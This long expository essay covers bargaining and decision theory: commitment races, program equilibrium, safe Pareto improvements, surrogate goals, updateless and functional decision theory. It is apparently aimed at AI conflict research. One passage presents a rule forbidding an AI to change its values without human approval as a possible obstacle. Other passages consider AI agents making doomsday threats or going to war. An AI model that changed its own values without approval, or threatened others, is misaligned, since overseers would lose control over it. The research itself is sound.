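The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions can give quite different divisions. Say Ann and Ben are dividing 100 acres, each acre is worth the same to either of them, and Ben cannot farm more than 50. The Nash solution maximizes the product of their gains, which gives them 50 acres each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most they could have got, in this case two-thirds, so Ann gets about 67 acres and Ben about 33. If Ann is committed to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and Ben to the Nash solution,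 they demand 117 acres between them, and each sees the other as a bully. If their commitments were reversed, they would demand only 83 acres and could share out the rest. The danger of incompatible demands is greatest when people adopt the idea of fairness that suits them, as they often do.

### Commitments that depend on the other side's

One remedy is to make each commitment depend on the other. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program equilibrium*, studied games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before it acts. In the race above, a driver could submit a program that waits if the other program is identical and races otherwise. If both submit it, both wait and get −0.5. A driver who submits anything else faces an opponent who races, and with $d$ at 4 per cent she can get no more than −0.88, so neither driver can gain by switching.

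These programs are fragile, because an extra space in one would make them race. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, mentions more robust versions, such as programs that cooperate if they can prove that the other will. He adds that an agent can use all of these programs while following causal decision theory, because one program's text causes what the other does.

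A harder problem is that conditional commitments can support too many outcomes. Kalai, Kalai, Lehrer and Samet (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, showed that two players with a rich enough set of conditional commitments can sustain any outcome that gives each at least what she could guarantee herself. In Chicken, a driver can guarantee −1 by swerving. The drivers could therefore agree to toss a fair coin for who swerves, which gives them −0.5 each, or a loaded coin that gives one of them −0.1 and the other −0.9. If one driver's program accepts only the fair coin and the other's accepts only the loaded one, the programs will not match, and if both are written to go straight without a match, the drivers crash.

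DiGiovanni separates collective action problems from bargaining problems. In a collective action problem, such as deciding whether to race when waiting is the only alternative, everyone agrees on which outcome would be better, and conditional commitments are enough to reach it. In a bargaining problem, the parties disagree about which of several good outcomes to aim for, and each can use commitments to try to force the one they prefer.

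A driver could avoid a crash by committing to go straight unless the other driver has also committed to it, but the Center on Long-Term Risk explains why she might refuse to add this clause. An opponent who reads it knows that she will swerve if he commits, so he has every reason to commit. Since she then always ends up swerving, the threshold is the same as for opponents who never yield, and the clause is worth having only if more than one opponent in ten has committed without looking. If all drivers believe that such opponents are rarer than that, they will all leave the clause out and become such opponents themselves.

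### A delay before commitments bind

In the game of chicken, two drivers who commit to going straight will crash if each learns of the other's commitment too late to withdraw. A compulsory delay would give them time. Suppose drivers can commit only through a public register, which records when each commitment arrives and makes it binding one minute later. At one second past noon, Alice commits to going straight. Bob does the same a second later, before seeing her entry. They now have most of a minute to notice the clash and withdraw.

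Before the minute is up, each sends the register a sealed decision to confirm or withdraw. Because Bob came second, the rules let him make his decision depend on Alice's, but she can't make hers depend on his. He writes that he will withdraw if she confirms. She confirms, so Bob's commitment lapses when the register opens the envelopes. She gets 0 and he gets −1. Without the delay, both would have got −10.

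The envelopes have to stay sealed, or Alice would prove at once that she meant to confirm and the delay would be useless. The rules therefore let anyone who learns a decision early cancel the commitment, as Bob could if Alice showed him hers.

Alice and Bob can also use the minute to find a better deal. Bob might offer to stop his car, admit defeat and pay Alice a little if she stops too. She would need to know that he would keep his word after she withdrew, so another rule lets him invite her to make her decision depend on his new commitment. She may decline.

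The register's main weakness is that it cannot stop people from binding themselves in other ways, such as throwing a steering wheel out of the window, so it works only if those ways are harder or less convincing. Alice could also get round the seal by announcing her decision and paying a trusted agent to lodge it for her, since Bob would believe her but could not cancel anything. Bob might refuse to withdraw because he wants a reputation for ruthlessness. Even if everyone follows the rules, there is still a race to register first, although coming second means losing 1 instead of 10. Anybody who expects to win an unregulated race has little reason to join, so the register would be easiest to set up before people knew who was fastest.

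### Keeping the demands and softening the conflict

Conditional commitments and delays are meant to prevent clashes. Safe Pareto improvements, which Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced formally in 2022, are meant to make them less harmful. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. It is safe if this holds whatever strategies the parties were going to use. If $\pi$ lists those strategies, $\Pi$ is the set of lists that might arise and $f$ is the change, then

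$$u_i(f(\pi))\ge u_i(\pi)\quad\text{for every party } i \text{ and every } \pi\in\Pi$$

In Oesterheld and Conitzer's setting, the parties hand the bargaining to representatives and change the game that the representatives play. They can do this without agreeing on what is fair, and even though they cannot predict how the representatives will bargain.

One example is a surrogate goal. Tobias Baumann coined the term in 2017 for an idea Oesterheld had proposed the year before, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Suppose an AI's owner fears that someone will threaten to destroy the AI's factories. She makes the AI dislike being squirted with a water pistol, and makes it respond to threats of squirting exactly as it would to threats against the factories. If squirting is slightly easier for the threatener, he will threaten that instead. He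 can demand as much as before, and the AI is just as likely to give in. But if it refuses and he carries out the threat, the AI is squirted and the factories are unharmed.

Another example is a renegotiation clause. The Center on Long-Term Risk imagines two agents negotiating over what values to give a successor. One will demand a half share whatever happens, and the other will demand 80 per cent and set off a doomsday device if refused. Each adds a clause to its strategy. If the talks fail and the other side has such a clause too, the agent will propose fighting without doomsday devices, and will do so if the other side proposes the same. Their unchanged demands still clash, but the result is less terrible. The group cites single combat, in which two champions fight in place of their armies, as one historical precedent.

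However, people who expect less severe consequences may take more risks. Suppose our two drivers fit bumpers that reduce the loss from a crash from 10 to 2. If each still commits with probability 1/19, the average payoff rises from −0.526 to −0.504. But committing is now worthwhile whenever the other driver's probability of committing is below 1/3. In the new symmetric equilibrium, each commits a third of the time, they crash in one game out of nine, and the average payoff falls to −0.667. The bumpers are a safe Pareto improvement for any fixed pair of strategies, but they leave both drivers worse off once the strategies adjust.

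A party will therefore want assurance that the other side will not demand more because a safety measure is in place. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers two forms of this assurance. Under participation independence, an agent demands what it would have demanded if the other side had not taken part. Under foreknowledge independence, it demands what it would have demanded if it had known beforehand that the other side would not take part. An agent that asks for 60 per cent whether or not its rival takes part meets the weaker condition, participation independence. If it would have asked for only 50 per cent had it known that the rival would stay out, it fails foreknowledge independence. The drivers with bumpers can also fail foreknowledge independence, by deciding to be bolder before they know whether the other car has bumpers too.

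Either assurance is hard to verify, because it concerns what an agent would have done in circumstances that did not arise. Parties may also insist on different safe improvements, which gives them something new to bargain over. DiGiovanni and colleagues showed in 2024 that agents can overcome these problems if they commit simultaneously, can check each other's hypothetical behaviour, and do not expect a rival who opts out to bargain harder against them. No agent then does worse than if it had given in completely. In Chicken, that would limit the loss from a clash to 1. This alone would not remove the temptation to commit, because going straight would never leave a driver worse off than swerving.

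Oesterheld has also pointed out that even if a change improves on everyone's default strategies, it may not be one that anyone should use, because a very different strategy might be even better.

The April 2026 agenda is mostly about keeping this option open. It warns that a developer could rule out surrogate goals by accident, for instance by forbidding an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal. The order of events may also matter, because an agent that sets its demands after adopting a surrogate goal cares about the threats they may provoke and so has a reason to keep them moderate. An agent lacks this reason if it sets its demands first, knowing that it will soon be protected.

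### Would capable agents race at all?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *Functional Decision Theory*, expects highly capable agents to avoid these races. In his view, a rational agent need not fear learning of a rival's commitment, because it can still refuse to give in. If others know that it refuses unfair demands, they gain nothing by making them and have no reason to race to commit first.

A common version of this policy is to ask for a fair share and to refuse unfair demands more often the more unfair they are. Suppose that an equal split is fair and that a refusal leaves both sides with nothing. One side should then refuse a demand for 60 per cent slightly more than one time in six, so that the other side expects a little less than 50 per cent from making it and would do better to ask for half. The policy also often allows a deal when people honestly disagree about what is fair. If Ann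 demands 67 acres and Ben thinks 50 is fair, he still accepts about three times in four, whereas Kokotajlo's two AIs would have gone to war.

DiGiovanni replies that the policy solves the whole problem only if nearly everyone adopts it or if other agents choose their demands in response to it. A rival who has already committed without looking at the fair agent's policy does neither. The fair agent can't call this irrational, since it also avoids making its own policy depend on the rival's. According to a comment on the Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda, threatening an agent that never gives in may be irrational ex post, but the threatener may have expected ex ante to meet a different sort of agent.

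The objection is correct, but the policy can still be worth following. Suppose that a fraction $b$ of rivals have blindly locked in a demand for 60 per cent, and that the others would demand 60 from an agent known to give in and 50 from an agent that follows the fair policy. Compared with giving in, the policy gains 10 against each responsive rival and loses about 6.7 against each blind one, because it gets 40 only five times in six. It is therefore worth following if $b$ is below 60 per cent. It cannot prevent conflict, since one in six of its meetings with blind rivals ends with nothing for either side.

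Yudkowsky has also suggested a way to soften refusals. Each side offers a series of deals that get steadily less fair to itself and worse for the other side, until the two series meet. Neither side gains by asking for more under this procedure, and both do better than they would by fighting. DiGiovanni accepts this but doubts that everyone would agree to take part. As with the bumpers, a rival who expects the agent to back down anyway may stay out, fearing that the agent would demand more if it knew that a destructive fight was ruled out.

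The online essay *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argued that artificial superintelligences (ASIs) would have no need to hurry, because an agent can take as long as it likes to choose a commitment, provided that it does not look at its rivals' commitments first. Two agents that do this might each claim 51 per cent of a pie and punish the overlap by destroying some of the other's share. Under the essay's rule, both end up with 47 per cent. The damage grows with the overlap, so two agents that each claimed 60 per cent would keep only 20 per cent under the same rule.

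Its author soon found what may be a fatal flaw. An agent could make an exception and give in to rivals who locked in their demands before they could have known about it. This seems harmless, because such rivals cannot have been responding to the exception. But if enough agents reason this way, rivals who commit in ignorance get what they demand, and agents again have a reason to race to commit.

Martín Soto, who has studied updateless decision-making, doubts that greater intelligence would solve the problem. He accepts Yudkowsky's point that an agent can learn something without letting it affect what it does. But the agent must still decide in advance which information may affect its choices, and agents with different priors will decide differently and may clash. Superintelligences will be very good at tasks of fixed difficulty, such as beating a human at the board game Go. But beating a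 copy of oneself does not get easier as one improves, and Soto thinks reaching an efficient bargain may be more like that. Smarter agents will find better ways to cooperate, but also better ways to get a little more than their share.

The two sides disagree less than this suggests. DiGiovanni expects that smart agents will usually avoid catastrophic conflict, partly because more kinds of agents will accept a fair demand than a greedy one. Kokotajlo says his own claims are vaguely stated and weakly held. He answers the objection that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people by pointing to three limits: people cannot bind themselves by editing their own code, usually have to worry about retaliation, and depend on their reputations. Some AI systems might have none of these limits.

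Experiments could help show how AI systems would behave in such situations. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether current models endorse irreversible commitments without considering safer ones, first in conversations and then in negotiations between AI agents that delegate to others. Its researchers have the informal impression that current models mostly reason poorly about safe Pareto improvements, even when given extensive background. The group also warns that results from today's models may not apply to later ones.

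## From single commitments to whole policies

Each device described so far covers one kind of situation. The back street keeps Ulysses out of one bar, and a contract to pay Omega is no help to a traveller stranded in the desert. An agent that wanted protection everywhere would need many devices, most of which it would never use. The alternative is a general way of choosing that leads the agent to do what a good device would have made it do.

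### Three ways through one tree

On Ulysses' walk home, the back street is worth 9 to him. The usual street is worth 10 if he doesn't stop and 2 if he ends up in the bar. There is a 60 per cent chance that his friends will call him in, and at the door he will want to go in. What he does at the office depends on how he plans. The usual names for the different ways of planning come from the economist Peter Hammond and the philosopher Edward McClennen, whose *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) defends resolute choice.

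A naive chooser picks the plan that looks best now without asking whether he will follow it. A sophisticated chooser predicts what his later self will prefer and plans around it, which Strotz called consistent planning. A resolute chooser carries out the plan he has adopted, even though he would now choose differently if he had no plan.

| Ulysses is | Plan at the office | If his friends call | Expected value, judged at the office |
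|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Usual street, walk past | He goes in | 5.2 |
| Sophisticated | Back street | He isn't there | 9 |
| Resolute | Usual street, walk past | He walks past | 10 |

Only the sophisticated Ulysses gives up anything for a device. The detour leaves him 1 worse off, and if there were no back street he would give up as much as 4.8 for something else that kept him out of the bar. The naive Ulysses doesn't see that he needs a device, and the resolute Ulysses can keep to his plan without one.

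At the office, the naive and the resolute Ulysses have the same plan and may be equally confident in it, so a man who feels resolute may be wrong. If he would keep his resolve at the door with probability $r$, the usual street is worth $10-4.8(1-r)$, which beats the back street only if $r$ is above 79 per cent. If he has walked past his friends on only three of the last five occasions, he should take the back street.

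Andreou describes a case in which sophistication is little help. A young woman wants a comfortable retirement, which requires her to save a little from most of her pay cheques. Each month she would rather leave the saving to her later selves. If she predicts that they won't save, her own contribution would be wasted, so she spends the money. She never saves, even though she would prefer saving every month to never saving. Finding a commitment device would solve the problem, but people who put things off may also put off looking for one.

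Two kinds of argument support the view that a rational agent can be resolute. The first is that it can be rational not to reopen a settled question. The second is that we should judge ways of deliberating instead of single acts, and that the best way of deliberating sometimes leads to an act one would rather not perform. The obvious objection to the second argument is that a good procedure can still produce a bad act. Andreou suspects that this contrast between procedure and act is too simple. She argues that the verdicts will not conflict if we judge both as wholes, or both moment by moment.

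Being resolute also helps when tastes are steady and the problem comes from a predictor. When Penelope cooks only if she predicts that Ulysses will come straight home, a naive follower of CDT stops for a beer and can expect 1.5, a sophisticated one takes the back street and gets 9, and a resolute one walks past and can expect 9.5. Constant discounting, Strotz's condition for consistency, would not help the naive Ulysses here. The wiki entry *Updateless Decision Theory* points out that CDT and EDT agents are dynamically inconsistent in the same way about counterfactual mugging, because they would agree to pay if asked before the toss but refuse afterwards.

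### Eve's apple

An agent may need to bind itself even if its tastes never change and nobody is predicting it. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, imagine that Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, so that he finishes within an hour. She may eat whatever she takes, but she will be expelled from Eden if she takes infinitely many.

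In Meacham's version, the first piece is half the apple, the second a quarter, and so on. Eve values each piece at its size and expulsion at −10. Suppose she is sure that taking one piece will not affect what she does about the others. If she is going to take only finitely many others, one more will not get her expelled. If she is going to take infinitely many, she will be expelled anyway and may as well have the extra piece. Either way she should take it. The same reasoning applies to every piece, so she eats the whole apple and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9.

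If Eve could bind herself to take the first ten pieces and no more, she would get 0.999 and stay in the Garden. (There is no best number to choose, since one more would always be slightly better.) A plan she can revise is useless, because after ten pieces she will have the same reason as before to take the eleventh. The binding also has to be extremely reliable. If she had even an independent one-in-ten-million chance of taking each later piece, she would be certain to take infinitely many.

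In defence of CDT, Arntzenius and his co-authors write that such agents are punished "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind". They support this by imagining an infinite line of advisers who decide for Eve from separate cubicles. Each decides about one piece and cares only about Eve. Adviser 37 cannot influence the others, so he does best for her by accepting piece 37. An adviser who followed EDT might refuse it, reasoning that the others probably think as he does and would then refuse too.

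Meacham also describes a case without infinities. Death has predicted which of two cities a man will visit, Damascus or Aleppo, and is waiting for him there. The man is halfway between them, an hour's walk from each, with five hours until nightfall, when jackals will eat him if he is still in the desert. As he walks towards Aleppo, he becomes more confident that Death is there, so under CDT he should turn round. The same thing then happens as he walks towards Damascus. He wanders back and forth for four hours, thirsty and tired, until he has just enough time to reach the nearer city. If he could bind himself to one city at the start, he would still probably die, but he could spend those four hours in a tavern instead of the desert.

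Meacham does not think this excuses CDT. Some of its defenders say the man could choose his city by tossing a coin that Death cannot foresee, which would give him an even chance of survival. Meacham replies that a man with such a coin faces a different problem. Being omniscient would also help him, but we do not excuse a theory's bad advice to ordinary people because it would give good advice to omniscient ones. The same reply applies to Eve, who cannot bind herself.

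He accepts a weaker principle, that a theory is not to blame for a disaster that no rule could avoid without binding. But Eve could stay in the Garden without binding herself if she followed a rule such as taking a hundred pieces and then stopping. Arntzenius and his co-authors would answer that at piece 101 she would be turning down a certain gain, and that if each of her choices is rational, nobody can fault her for the whole series. The dispute is about whether to assess her choices one at a time or all together.

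### Meacham's rule

Meacham's own suggestion is that an agent should do what it would have bound itself to do at the outset, if it had been able to. He defines a comprehensive strategy as a function that assigns an act to every decision problem the agent could face, where a decision problem consists of its beliefs, its values and its available acts. He scores each strategy $s$ by its committal expected utility:

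$$\text{CoEU}(s)=\sum_w c_0(w:s)\,u_0(w)$$

Here $u_0(w)$ is the value the agent initially gave to the possible world $w$, and $c_0(w:s)$ is the probability it initially gave to $w$ on the supposition that it follows $s$. One can interpret this supposition as either CDT or EDT does. The agent finds the strategy with the highest score and performs the act that this strategy assigns to its present situation.

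The agent doesn't need willpower, foresight or a plan to qualify. It can also respond to what it learns, because a strategy may assign different acts to different beliefs, but later evidence doesn't change how strategies are scored.

Meacham admits that the rule has an awkward consequence. Suppose an alcoholic enjoys the atmosphere of a bar but expects to drink if she goes there. The best strategy is to go and not drink, so under the rule she should go, even though she will probably drink. Likewise, Ulysses should take the usual street, because the best strategy includes walking past his friends. But if he then goes in, he would have done better to take the back street. The rule is good advice for someone who will carry out the whole strategy, but anyone who won't still needs sophisticated choice.

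Using the agent's initial values is also risky, because it would require Mark, the eleven-year-old who dislikes girls, to avoid them for the rest of his life. Meacham mentions a variant that uses the agent's present values and its present estimate of its initial beliefs. This variant protects an agent against being misled by evidence but not against a change of taste, so it would release Mark but also Ulysses, who at the door values the bar at 12 and home at 10.

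### Wei Dai and the choice of a policy

Updateless choice is closely related to Meacham's rule. The online *Timeline of decision theory* dates the first description of updateless choice to 13 August 2009, when the computer engineer Wei Dai published *Towards a New Decision Theory* on LessWrong. That was five months after Nesov's post on counterfactual mugging.

Dai asks the reader to imagine being a program that receives all its memories and observations as input and must return an output. The program works out what would follow from each possible output. If a predictor runs a copy of the program, or any program that always gives the same answers, the choice also determines what that program returns. The program then picks the output with the best expected result over all the possible worlds it cared about to begin with.

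Before choosing, an ordinary agent discards the worlds its observations have ruled out. Dai's program does not, so it pays in counterfactual mugging. Its response to the losing toss also determines what Omega does after the winning one, and the program still gives the winning toss half the weight.

A program that chooses a whole policy in advance still takes evidence into account. In another of Dai's examples, somebody removes balls one by one from an urn of five red and five white balls, and the program has to state the probability that the next ball is red. The program has a separate answer for every sequence of draws, and its answer after one red ball is scored only in the cases where the first ball was red. The best answer in those cases is 4/9, the same answer it would give if it updated on what it saw.

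Dai's first version chose the output for each input separately, and he had assumed that this would produce the best overall policy. According to a passage quoted in *UDT1.01*, he then found an apparent counterexample. The difficulty arises, for example, when two copies of one program are in different rooms, one red and one blue. Each presses button A or button B, and they win $10 each if they press different buttons. The copy in the red room should press whichever button the other will not press, but the other copy is reasoning the same way, so neither can choose without knowing the other's choice. If the program instead compares whole policies, "A if red, B if blue" is better than "A in both". The policy with the buttons reversed is equally good, but both copies will break the tie in the same way.

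Dai made this change in February 2010. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, describes the revised program. Before it looks at any input, it calculates the expected utility of every possible mapping from inputs to outputs. When an input arrives, it only has to look up the answer in the best mapping. Writing $\pi$ for a policy, $o$ for an outcome, $U$ for its utility and $P$ for the prior (the probabilities assigned before taking account of the evidence), we can state updateless choice as

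$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\sum_{o}P(o\mid\pi)\,U(o)$$

On observing $x$, the agent does $\pi^*(x)$.

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, for example, the agent sees whether the second box is full before choosing. The predictor, which is right 99 per cent of the time, has put $1 million in that box only if it predicted that the agent would leave the $1,000 on seeing the million. The agent may see a full or an empty box and can take or leave the $1,000 in either case, so there are four possible policies.

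| If the box is full | If the box is empty | Chance of a full box | Expected winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the $1,000 | Take it | 99% | $990,010 |
| Leave the $1,000 | Leave it | 99% | $990,000 |
| Take the $1,000 | Take it | 1% | $11,000 |
| Take the $1,000 | Leave it | 1% | $10,010 |

An updateless agent follows the first row. When it sees a full box, it leaves the $1,000, although taking it would raise its total from $1,000,000 to $1,001,000. An agent that follows CDT or EDT compares only those two sums and takes everything, so it ends up in the third row.

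In ordinary life the two ways of choosing usually agree. Suppose that the policy does not affect how likely each observation is, and that the agent's response to one observation makes no difference to what happens after any other. The sum then splits into separate parts, one for each observation:

$$\sum_{o}P(o\mid\pi)\,U(o)=\sum_x P(x)\,E[U\mid x,\pi(x)]$$

The agent can maximize the total by maximizing each part separately, as an agent that updates in the ordinary way does. The urn satisfies both conditions. Transparent Newcomb violates the first, because the chance of seeing a full box depends on how the agent would respond to one. Counterfactual mugging violates the second, because what the agent would do on tails affects what it receives on heads.

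### Functional decision theory

Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed in 2017, builds on this idea. An agent that follows it treats its choice as the output of a mathematical function that may be computed in several places, such as its own head, a predictor's model and a twin's head. It chooses the output it wants the function to give in all of these places.

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, by MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, breaks the theory into two separate changes to CDT. Its diagrams contain one node for the agent's act, $D$, and another for the rule that produces the act, $\tilde D$. The two theories calculate expected utility as follows:

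$$\text{CDT: } E[U\mid do(D=d),\,\text{observations}]\qquad \text{FDT: } E[U\mid do(\tilde D=\tilde d)]$$

The symbol $do$ means setting something from outside and seeing what changes as a result. A CDT agent imagines setting its act while taking its observations as given. An FDT agent instead imagines setting its rule, and it is updateless because it does not take its observations as given.

Both parts of that change are necessary. An agent that looks for the best rule after seeing a full box, and takes the full box as given, will choose the rule of taking both boxes.

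CDT and FDT also differ in what counts as an effect. In the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, two agents with identical source code must each cooperate or defect. Physically changing one agent's rule would not change the other's, so a CDT agent defects. But the same code produces both rules, so if it had produced a different rule, both agents would have had that rule. An FDT agent counts this logical connection as an effect of its choice, so it cooperates.

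Combining the two changes in every possible way gives six theories. "Updateful" means that the agent takes its observations as given.

| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent Newcomb | Twin Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updateful CDT (ordinary CDT) | Take both | Take both | Defect |
| Updateful EDT (ordinary EDT) | Take one | Take both | Cooperate |
| Updateful FDT | Take one | Take both | Cooperate |
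| Updateless CDT | Take one | Take one | Defect |
| Updateless EDT | Take one | Take one | Cooperate |
| Updateless FDT (ordinary FDT) | Take one | Take one | Cooperate |

The agent's choice in the transparent problem depends on whether it is updateless, and in the twin problem it depends on how the agent connects its choice with other events. FDT's reference to logic is also its weak point, because nobody knows how to find out, even in principle, what would be different if a piece of code had produced another rule. We can in principle estimate the physical effects of an act by assigning acts at random to similar agents and watching what happens. To estimate what an act is evidence of, we only need to observe what similar agents do and how they fare. MacDermott and his co-authors think that updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, because it avoids this problem and seems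 to disagree with FDT only in cases that may not be well defined.

Decision theorists still disagree about whether any updateless theory is correct about the transparent problem. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz holds that the rational choice is to take both boxes, which guarantees the agent $1,000 more than it would otherwise get. He agrees that nearly everyone who takes only one box leaves with a million dollars. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that leaving the $1,000 is rational if doing so makes agents rich. Both sides accept the value of every policy in the table above, but they disagree about whether belonging to the best policy makes an act rational.

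### Binding acts and updateless choice compared

If an updateless agent uses the prior that a binding agent would have used, it makes the same bets as an agent that has bound itself perfectly, but it arrives at them differently.

An agent that binds itself must do so before a deadline. Suppose that in transparent Newcomb the predictor makes its forecast on Monday and the agent sees the boxes on Friday. Somebody offers the agent a free device that will make it leave the $1,000 if the other box is full.

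| When the device is offered | CDT agent | EDT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday, before the forecast | Accepts | Accepts |
| Wednesday, after the forecast | Refuses | Accepts |
| Friday, facing a full box | Refuses | Refuses |

On Wednesday the CDT agent refuses the device because it can no longer affect what is in the box and could only cost the agent $1,000. The EDT agent accepts because being bound is good evidence that the box is full. By Friday the EDT agent can see that the box is full, so it no longer has that reason to accept. The deadline for binding a CDT agent is therefore the forecast, and for an EDT agent it is the moment it looks in the box. An updateless agent has no deadline, because it leaves the $1,000 on Friday without being bound, even if it has never heard of the game before.

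This difference matters to anyone who holds, as Arntzenius and his co-authors do, that a disaster does not count against a theory if binding would prevent it. Meacham points out that if the predictor makes its forecast before the agent is born, a CDT agent can never bind itself in time, even in the original closed-box problem. So on the view of Arntzenius and his co-authors, the closed-box problem would still count against CDT, while the transparent version would not count against EDT.

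He also discusses a case, devised by Arntzenius, in which EDT agents do badly unless they bind themselves. The Yankees will play the Red Sox ten times and have a 90 per cent chance of winning each game. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether it will win the bet. An EDT agent backs the Red Sox whichever answer it hears, because winning $2 is better than winning $1 and losing $1 is better than losing $2. It can expect to lose $7 over the ten games, whereas a CDT agent backs the Yankees every time and can expect to win $7. An EDT agent that bound itself before hearing the first prediction would also back the Yankees, as would an updateless one.

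A CDT agent can have reason to bind itself if it does not know whether the forecast has already happened. In the closed-box problem, binding itself to take one box costs it $1,000 for certain. If the forecast is still to come, binding also raises the chance of the million from 1 to 99 per cent, which is worth $980,000. So the agent should bind itself if there is more than about a 0.1 per cent chance that the forecast has not happened yet. If it expects to learn the forecast's date before it has to choose, it can do better by binding itself to take one box only if the forecast came after the binding. A CDT agent that could rewrite its own decision rule would include the same condition, so it would still take both boxes whenever the forecast came before the rewrite.

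Whether an updateless version of CDT avoids this limit depends on when the agent evaluates its policies. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, consider a predictor that bases its forecast on the agent's DNA at birth. After birth, the agent's choice of policy cannot causally influence the forecast, so CDT still recommends the policy of taking both boxes. The table of six theories assumes instead that the forecast depends on the agent's rule.

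Binding also costs more than being updateless. In the transparent game, an EDT agent would pay up to $979,010 for the device on Wednesday, which is the difference between the first and third rows of the table of policies. An updateless agent pays nothing to be bound, but it loses just as much as a bound agent when the bet goes against it. It still gives up $1,000 whenever it sees a full box and $100 whenever Omega's coin lands tails.

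An updateless agent may also need commitment devices to show others what it will do. A house buyer's firm disposition not to pay more than $16,000 gains the buyer nothing if the seller has no way of knowing about it, but the seller can read a contract. An updateless agent that deals with people who cannot predict it should therefore sign contracts as readily as anyone else.

Finally, an agent that binds itself uses the beliefs it has at the time, including everything it has learned so far, whereas an updateless agent uses a prior, and somebody has to decide how much evidence that prior leaves out. Meacham lists three candidates for his own rule: the beliefs the agent actually began with, those it ought to have with no evidence at all, and those an ideal agent in its position would begin with.

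### An agent that might be the forecast

Some philosophers have tried to reach the updateless answer without giving up CDT. They suggest that a very good predictor may forecast the agent's choice by simulating the agent. An agent facing Newcomb's boxes then cannot be sure whether it is the real agent or the simulation. If it is the simulation, its choice causes the predictor to fill the opaque box or leave it empty.

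Let $s$ be the probability that the agent is the simulation, and suppose that it cares only about what the real agent wins. If it is the simulation, taking one box gains $1,000,000. If it is the real agent, taking one box loses $1,000. Taking one box is therefore better when $s$ is above 1/1,001, or about 0.1 per cent. If the two possibilities are equally likely, the expected advantage of taking one box is $499,500.

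The same reasoning seems to apply to the transparent version. The predictor might simulate an agent seeing a full box to find out what the agent would do. A CDT agent that sees a million dollars should then leave the $1,000 if it thinks there is even a small chance that the money and the box are simulated.

Cooper and colleagues asked how far this approach can go. A fallible predictor already complicates it. Suppose the forecast is right 75 per cent of the time because the predictor tosses a coin, simulates the agent on tails, and fills the box at random on heads. One view gives each result of the toss a probability of one half, which makes the chance of being the simulation 1/4. Another counts expected copies of the agent, two on tails and one on heads, which makes the chance 1/3. Under either view, the agent should take one box here, but only the second has a general guarantee. When outcomes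 depend on the agent's choice only through exact copies of the agent, a CDT agent that counts copies this way can always follow the policy that is best ex ante.

Many forecasts do not come from copies. In one of the paper's examples, Dorothea and her identical twin Theodora face a Prisoner's Dilemma. Theodora decides twice, with a drug that stops her remembering the first time, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea thinks that if she cooperates with probability $p$, Theodora will cooperate on each occasion with probability

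$$F(p)=\tfrac16+2p^2-\tfrac43p^3$$

Theodora acts exactly as though she ran three simulations of Dorothea and followed the majority five times in six, although she runs none. Over two decisions that makes six simulations, so Dorothea should behave as if there were a 1/7 chance that she is the real Dorothea and a 6/7 chance that she is one of the simulations.

Cooper and colleagues show that suitable beliefs exist whenever the other party's behaviour changes smoothly with the agent's policy. If the behaviour changes continuously but has sharp corners, they can find beliefs that come as close to suitable as they like. They cannot always do so if the behaviour jumps, as it would with a predictor that fills the box only for agents who are completely certain to take only one box. In some of these cases, no reasonable theory of where the agent might be located will make CDT agree with the best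 policy.

The result shows only that the best policy is among those a CDT agent could settle on, and there may be others it could settle on instead. The beliefs are also hard to accept when the predictor plainly runs no simulation. Penelope predicts what Ulysses will do from years of living with him, so it would be odd for him to wonder, outside the bar, whether he is a thought in her head. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent should perhaps identify with anything that is certain to act as it does. But an agent that accepts this to get the right answer has moved considerably closer to FDT.

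### Updateless choice as a theory of commitment

Another proposal leaves CDT and EDT as they are and gives the updateless part a different name. In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”*, Schmied argues that academic philosophers have been working on decision theory, which is about which choices are rational, while LessWrong's writers have been working on "commitment theory", which is about how we should force our future selves to be irrational.

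A person could make one "great commitment" to do whatever it would have been good to have precommitted to, instead of preparing separately for every case like the predictor's blackmail. Schmied regards this commitment as good by definition, and says that someone who makes it will in practice act like a follower of FDT. They need not believe they can influence the past. When the rescued hitchhiker reaches the cash machine, she can think that paying is irrational and still pay, out of a kind of loyalty to her earlier self.

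Schmied's proposal differs from resolute choice and Meacham's rule mainly in that McClennen and Meacham have to say it is rational for her to pay, and Schmied does not. This makes the advice easier to accept for somebody who shares Schwarz's view of rationality. It also makes the theory depend on psychology, because the commitment works only if a person can become so attached to it that they will act on it later. Schmied thinks that people can, and compares it to deciding at night to get up early. Elster would object that such a resolve has no outside cause to hold it in place.

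Dai objected in the comments that the proposal gives up the word "rational" too soon. He would prefer a single account of rationality on which one should always do what is rational, and he thinks nobody has yet shown that no such account exists. He also worried that winning people over with a compromise might leave them with a muddled idea that is hard to correct later. Schmied answered that the subject already has two parts, since whether to be updateless is a separate question from whether to follow CDT or EDT. The table of six theories supports this reply. But Schmied concedes in a footnote that the framing ultimately fails, because nobody can justify these choices without saying something about what exists and what depends on what.

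Forecasts made before the commitment are another difficulty. Schmied answers that nobody has studied us closely enough for this to matter, because a predictor would have needed to distinguish, years ago, a person who would one day make the commitment from one who had always followed FDT. This is convincing for humans but less so for computer programs, since MacDermott and his co-authors point out that other agents may be able to copy or inspect an AI system's code.

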